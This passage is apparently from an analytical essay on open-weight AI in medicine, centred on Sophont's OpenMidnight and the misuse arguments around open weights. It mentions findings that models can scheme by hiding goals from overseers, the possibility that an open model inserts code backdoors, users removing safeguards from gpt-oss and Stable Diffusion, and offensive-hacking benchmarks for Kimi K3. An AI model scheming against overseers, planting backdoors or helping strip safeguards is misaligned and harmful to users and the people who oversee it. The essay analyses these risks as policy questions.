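OpenMidnight could be fully open because the slides it was trained on were already public. The model described in the manifesto would need scans, notes, laboratory results and perhaps genetic data from the same patients. Linked records are more useful than separate ones, but they are easier to trace to a person, even without a name. Sophont will therefore find it harder to publish its training data as it gets closer to building that model.

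Abraham could answer this by publishing the weights and describing the data, which the Open Source Initiative accepts, or by training only on public data. The first option gives up exact reproducibility and may not fully solve the privacy problem, because a model can memorise some of its training data. Training only on public data worked for tissue slides on the available benchmarks, but no one has shown that it works for linked patient records.

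Privacy is also a reason to publish weights, since a hospital can then keep its records in-house. Google Research's *MedGemma*, which introduces the company's open medical models, lists flexibility and privacy among their advantages over models accessed through an interface. The privacy objection is therefore serious for open data but much weaker for open weights, and most of what the manifesto promises hospitals requires only the weights.

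### Are specialised models worth building?

A June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* raised a different doubt. It found that the leading general models beat specialised clinical tools in all three evaluations, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026). In one evaluation, the clinical tools did no better than the AI summary above Google's search results. The preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that many doctors use, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a 1,000-item test.

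Both clinical tools were proprietary, as were the general models that beat them. The study therefore provides evidence about specialisation but little about openness. It is still bad news for a company that builds models only for medicine, because customers may decide that a general model is good enough.

Medmarks helps to explain the result. Medical training usually improved a model. Google's MedGemma 27B, for example, scored 0.502 on the checkable tasks, against 0.461 for the general Gemma 3 of the same size. But GPT-5.1, a general model, scored 0.640. Starting with a much stronger model therefore helps more than specialisation, which gives a moderate gain. The best plan for an open medical laboratory may be to fine-tune the strongest open model it can find. It would then depend on other companies continuing to release such models, which Dean Ball doubts they can afford to do.

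Harvard Medical School's *Greater competition between AI diagnostic tools should benefit patients and clinicians* compares open and proprietary models more directly. It reports that an open model matched a leading proprietary one on difficult diagnostic cases. The models were older, but the result is consistent with the Medmarks finding that the gap between open and proprietary models in medicine can be small.

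MeditronFO goes further than Sophont has in clinical text. EPFL gave general models medical training, and every one improved. The largest gain was 6.6 percentage points on medical exams, for a version of Apertus, the fully open Swiss national model. Clinicians helped build the models, and the team has begun testing them in real settings. Mary-Anne Hartley, the doctor who directs the laboratory, argues that health systems can keep more control over models like these than over proprietary ones.

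EPFL calls the models competitive, but their improvement over the starting model doesn't establish how they compare with the best closed ones. They do show that a medical language model can be open from its first training data onwards, which is more than "a DeepSeek for medical AI" would require. As a public university, EPFL also doesn't have to earn back an investor's money from what it gives away.

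## Misuse and security objections to open weights

Critics of open weights worry mainly about the strongest general models, which can write software and break into computer networks. OpenMidnight turns tissue images into lists of numbers and would be of little use to a criminal.

### Abraham's statements on risk and regulation

Abraham has no known statements on the misuse of open weights, the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, California's AI safety bill SB 1047 or the safety of Chinese models. He may have made some on X, which he told his Bluesky followers would probably always be the fastest place to hear from him. His Bluesky posts are mostly short notices of new research. Around December 2024 he shared a paper which found that several leading models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1, were capable of scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge.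 He quoted the finding without adding an opinion.

Abraham's nearest known remarks on regulation concern medical products. According to the summary of his March 2026 interview on The Information Bottleneck, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules are more flexible than most people think, and text-based software that helps doctors make decisions can be sold without the agency's approval. These rules protect patients from bad products and have little to do with how someone might misuse a published model.

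The open letters don't reveal his views either. In March 2023 more than 1,100 people called for a six-month pause on building more powerful AI. Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, was among them (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Abraham was working part-time for Stability then, but employees often disagree with their chief executives. The main letter in favour of open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July 2026. Its signatories are all organisations. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla, but Sophont and MedARC were not on the list. Sophont advertises open weights on its homepage, so its absence is little evidence of disagreement.

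The replies to the misuse objection therefore come from other people.

### The misuse argument

The objection combines four claims: a developer cannot take back published weights, users can remove the safeguards, the developer cannot see what users do with the model, and the model is now capable enough for this to matter.

Advocates of open weights concede that a release is permanent. Microsoft accepts in its letter that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can withdraw the model for everyone at once, but if it has published the weights, it can only release a better version and hope that people switch.

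There is also little dispute that users can remove safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report, makes this point about open-weight models in general. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives the example of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language model, which has appeared in hundreds of altered versions since its release. In a harmless case from Abraham's own research, the team behind the chest X-ray generator switched off Stable Diffusion's safety filter. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot limit such changes to radiologists, so criminals can alter the model too.

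Besides relying on refusals, closed developers prevent misuse by scanning requests and answers for signs of abuse, and they can suspend accounts. Downloaded models don't come with this monitoring or enforcement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the original developer doesn't control who gets the model or how they alter it. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises the president on telecommunications, raised this problem in relation to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was concerned about people who could not build an advanced model themselves or trick a closed one into helping them.

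All of this was also true of Stable Diffusion in 2022, so the argument depends heavily on how capable the newest models have become. Tests of hacking ability show rapid improvement. NIST, the US standards institute, scored DeepSeek's original R1 at 26.7 on CVE-Bench, which measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released later in 2025, scored 50.5, compared with 65.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

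In the summer of 2026, government testers gave Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, a simulated company network to attack. TechInformed reports that it completed 17 steps on average. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for such attacks in June, completed 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The difference is larger than it looks, because the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. The testers still concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

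Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern on a private company's test of long, complicated attacks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of the tasks early in 2026, and K3 did so a few months later. Irregular found that the best closed models were still clearly ahead, mainly because they worked more reliably over long operations, and they did not seem to know much more about security.

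### Marginal risk and the benefit to defenders

The main reply is that critics should count only the marginal risk of a release, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models and other tools. If a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the weights prevents little harm and still deprives researchers of a useful model.

OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. It delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing, trained the model under controlled conditions to perform malicious tasks, and measured how dangerous it became. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and released it. Abraham later asked on Bluesky whether anyone had improved gpt-oss with further training, work that the release made possible.

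OpenAI's test was serious because it measured the model in the form a determined attacker would use. But the Centre for Future Generations objects that the standard keeps shifting and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. If, for example, each of ten successive releases made attackers 10% more effective than the one before, each developer could truthfully say that it had added little, but attackers would end up about 2.6 times as effective as they were at the start. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, although someone would have to decide where to set it.

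The result also depends on how well closed models resist misuse. If attackers can easily get around a closed model's safeguards, an equally capable open model adds little risk. If the safeguards mostly work, a somewhat weaker open model may still be more useful to an attacker.

Other advocates argue that open weights help defenders. Microsoft's letter says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' in order to detect and simulate attacks, and that many teams can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has more than 1,800 signatures, also argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

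*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a real incident in which users of a closed model unintentionally launched a significant cyberattack. Safeguards prevented other closed models from helping with the defence, and an open model helped instead. This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder legitimate work, as Stable Diffusion's filter did for the X-ray team. However, the developer of a closed model could fix part of the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version. Defenders also benefit only if somebody installs the repairs, and an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired system.

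### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models still lag behind closed ones. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

TechInformed reported that four publicly available closed models had already completed the simulated attack that the government testers used to test K3, and that the two best succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. This supports the marginal-risk reply, because an attacker who could get past those models' safeguards already had a stronger tool than K3.

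A lag of several months gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model that is equally good at exploiting them. How much that helps depends on whether defenders use the time. If the gap stays the same, people will also be able to run models with the hacking abilities of today's best closed models, without any safeguards, within about seven months. This complicates the marginal-risk reply, because a new open model may add little to what closed models can do but still add a lot to what people can do unsupervised.

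### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

People who call DeepSeek unsafe often mean one of two unrelated things. One is how the company's app handles users' data. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the app stores details such as internet addresses, device information and typing patterns on DeepSeek's servers, although Western technology companies collect similar data. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machine avoids this, because no data has to leave it. A hospital that cannot afford the hardware for the full R1 could use one of the smaller versions. If it rents the full model from another host, its records still go to an outside company.

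The other concern is flaws that DeepSeek's training put into the weights, which a local copy shares with the hosted one. NIST's testing centre found an updated version of R1 to be the most censored Chinese model it had examined. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as the updated R1 in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a check in one language can miss censorship in another. Users can reduce such bias by training the model further, and The Algorithmic Bridge considers DeepSeek's models more malleable than the main closed ones for that reason.

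Hidden flaws are harder to deal with because users don't know what to correct. Willison (2025) points out that, because the training data is secret, nobody can conclusively rule out that an open-weight model would insert backdoors, or concealed ways into a system, when it writes code. Testers can try thousands of prompts and still miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. In medicine, a model might similarly give poor advice about an uncommon condition, even if nobody intended it to.

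Closed models have this problem too, and outsiders have even fewer ways to investigate them. Unlike the misuse objection, it is therefore an argument for more openness. Public training data would let people look for the source of a fault, though they might not find it. On this point, OpenMidnight, with its public slides and training code, is a better example for medicine than the DeepSeek releases that Abraham held up.

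### Medical models and the strongest general models

The misuse objection barely applies to the models that Sophont has released. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) singled out Anthropic's absence from the July letter, but even Anthropic accepts the case for models like these. In its reply to the letter, Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said it had never advocated a ban. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments having more powerful AI than the United States. He also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation of closed models, while the July letter defended distillation as a normal technique.

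Some supporters of open source have made a similar distinction. In April 2023, LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* called for rules proportionate to risk, with lighter treatment for small and specialised models and secure testing for the most dangerous systems. Abraham is not among its named supporters, but the rules it proposes would suit his company well.

SB 1047 shows how regulation of large models could affect a small medical laboratory. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the California bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune. Developers would have had to take reasonable precautions against misuse and unsafe modification, which is difficult for anyone who publishes weights. The *Open Letter* urging California's governor to veto the bill argued that it would stifle open-source AI, and he vetoed it in September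 2024. OpenMidnight's $1,600 training run fell far below these thresholds. But Sophont's planned combined model may well need a large language model to start from, and fewer companies might have released one if the bill had become law.

This dependence is the best reason to extend the medical case to general models. The Medmarks results suggest that a stronger starting model improves medical performance more than medical training does, so a laboratory that can use only weak open models will probably build worse tools. That doesn't mean the laboratory needs the strongest model on release day. Hospitals adopt new software slowly and can often afford to run only smaller models. Delaying the most capable releases by some months would harm them much less than a permanent ban, and it would give defenders more time.

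*Beyond the Binary* proposes something similar, with developers opening a model only once they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. OpenMidnight would pass easily, but Kimi K3 might not, because users can remove its safeguards and the government testers found that it could attack weakly defended company systems. Any such rule would also need to apply to Chinese companies, which make many of the strongest open models. The US and Chinese governments both signalled in July 2026 that they might restrict these models, but Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes different motives. Washington wanted to protect investment in American models, while Beijing was considering limits on exports of its own technology.

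Developers might also reduce the risk of releasing a strong model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, because a user who strips out the model's refusals cannot extract information it was never trained on. Hospitals would lose almost nothing if developers left out material on breaking into networks, but removing material on viruses, bacteria and poisons to prevent biological or chemical attacks could make a model much less useful to doctors, who need that information too. A combined medical model built on a strong language model and trained on genetic and laboratory data would raise the same problem, and its developer would have to test it for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights.
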